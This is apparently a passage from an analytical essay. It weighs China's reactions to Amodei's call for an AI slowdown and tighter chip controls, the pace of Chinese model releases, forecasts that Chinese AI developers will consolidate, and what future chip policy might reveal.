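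Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper efforts to govern AI.

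Chinese researchers raised more detailed objections. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argued that stricter testing and audits would slow smaller companies more than the leaders, which can afford them.

Xiang's objection is strong. Amodei's position gave Chinese companies no reason to slow down, because they would lose chips either way. His position is still consistent, since a bigger lead would give American companies more time to be careful. None of the leading Chinese developers seems to have publicly answered the essay.

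Chinese developers kept releasing models, and Ishtiaque counted 16 in September. IT之家 had listed only ten between 1 June and 14 August, or about four a month, but said that its list was incomplete and left out models for robots. The difference may come mostly from what each count includes, so the counts are not good evidence that developers sped up in response to the essay.

These releases are weak evidence for the home-market view because there is little sign that American developers had slowed down. Global Times cites the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work, and lists the company's agreements to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. It also mentions OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, but that came out before the essay, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise.

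Chinese developers also had no time to react, because a large model takes months to train. Since the essay called for tighter chip limits, a developer that took it seriously had good reason to finish training before the US government acted. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access. Both explanations therefore predict what happened, and the events of September 2026 give little reason to prefer one over the other.

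### Whether only three or four will survive

Liang expects most Chinese developers to drop out. He told investors that the United States had perhaps three companies building leading models, while China had far too many doing the same work. He said the Chinese companies had all entered because they thought profits were high and would leave when they found otherwise, eventually leaving "three or four in real competition", in Momentum Works' translation.

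Money is concentrating on a few companies. In *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, Peng (2026) described DeepSeek's second funding round as one of the largest private rounds ever raised by an AI company. Tencent invested even though it builds its own models. If more platforms invested in a leading developer and stopped training their own large models, the field could shrink quickly.

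The number of developers has grown so far. In October, five months after Liang's forecast, The Information was still reporting new entrants. The ten summer releases covered by IT之家 came from eight companies. Rising prices since August have also made it easier for weaker developers to stay in the market.

Liang's reasoning applies better to start-ups such as Zhipu, which sell little besides access to their models, than to Xiaomi or Alibaba, whose other businesses can fund their models. Liang also gave no date for the forecast, and investors would assume that DeepSeek was one of the survivors. The field will probably shrink eventually because training costs keep rising, but over the next few years six or seven serious developers seem at least as likely as three or four.

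Fewer developers would probably mean weaker price competition and fewer releases. Four companies can watch one another closely and avoid a price war much more easily than a dozen can, although price wars can happen even between two companies.

The effect on the capability race could be the opposite. Suppose twelve developers have 20,000 chips each. If eight closed and the other four divided their chips equally, each survivor would have 60,000. By the same rough calculation as before, tripling a developer's computing power would cut its lag by about nine months. The survivors could also hire the best researchers from the companies that closed. Liang made a similar point in calling China's spread of resources wasteful.

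Looser US chip controls would probably delay consolidation among Chinese AI developers, because weak developers would find it easier to keep training models. Tighter controls would favour companies that already own many chips or can pay high prices for them. They could therefore slow Chinese developers at first but leave China with fewer, stronger ones.

### What to watch for

The next useful date is 17 February 2027, when existing overseas data centres need their licences. Moonshot's next major model would normally come out around January or soon after. If that model is six months late and Moonshot has lost its overseas chips, the company's forecast will look sound. But this would test only how much chips matter, because under both explanations developers with fewer chips will train models more slowly.

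Looser controls would be a much better test of the explanations, especially if relations between the governments improved and Beijing let companies buy the chips. Under the home-market view, developers would use the chips to train bigger models, release them sooner and cut prices. If the wish to beat America drives the capability race, they would use more of the chips to serve paying customers and fewer for training. DeepSeek's response would be poor evidence, because its AGI ambitions would keep it training either way. Alibaba and Tencent would provide better evidence because they answer to ordinary shareholders.

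A real American slowdown would also be informative, because it would show whether Chinese developers kept improving at the same rate once they had caught up. It would have to last longer than the time by which Chinese models trail American ones, which might mean a year. Outsiders would have to be able to confirm the slowdown, and the chip rules would have to stay the same throughout.

A fall in the number of Chinese developers would also test the home-market view. If that view is right, releases would become less frequent if only four developers remained, with the same total number of chips and no improvement in relations with the United States. If the four released models just as often, the number of domestic competitors would matter less than it now seems to.
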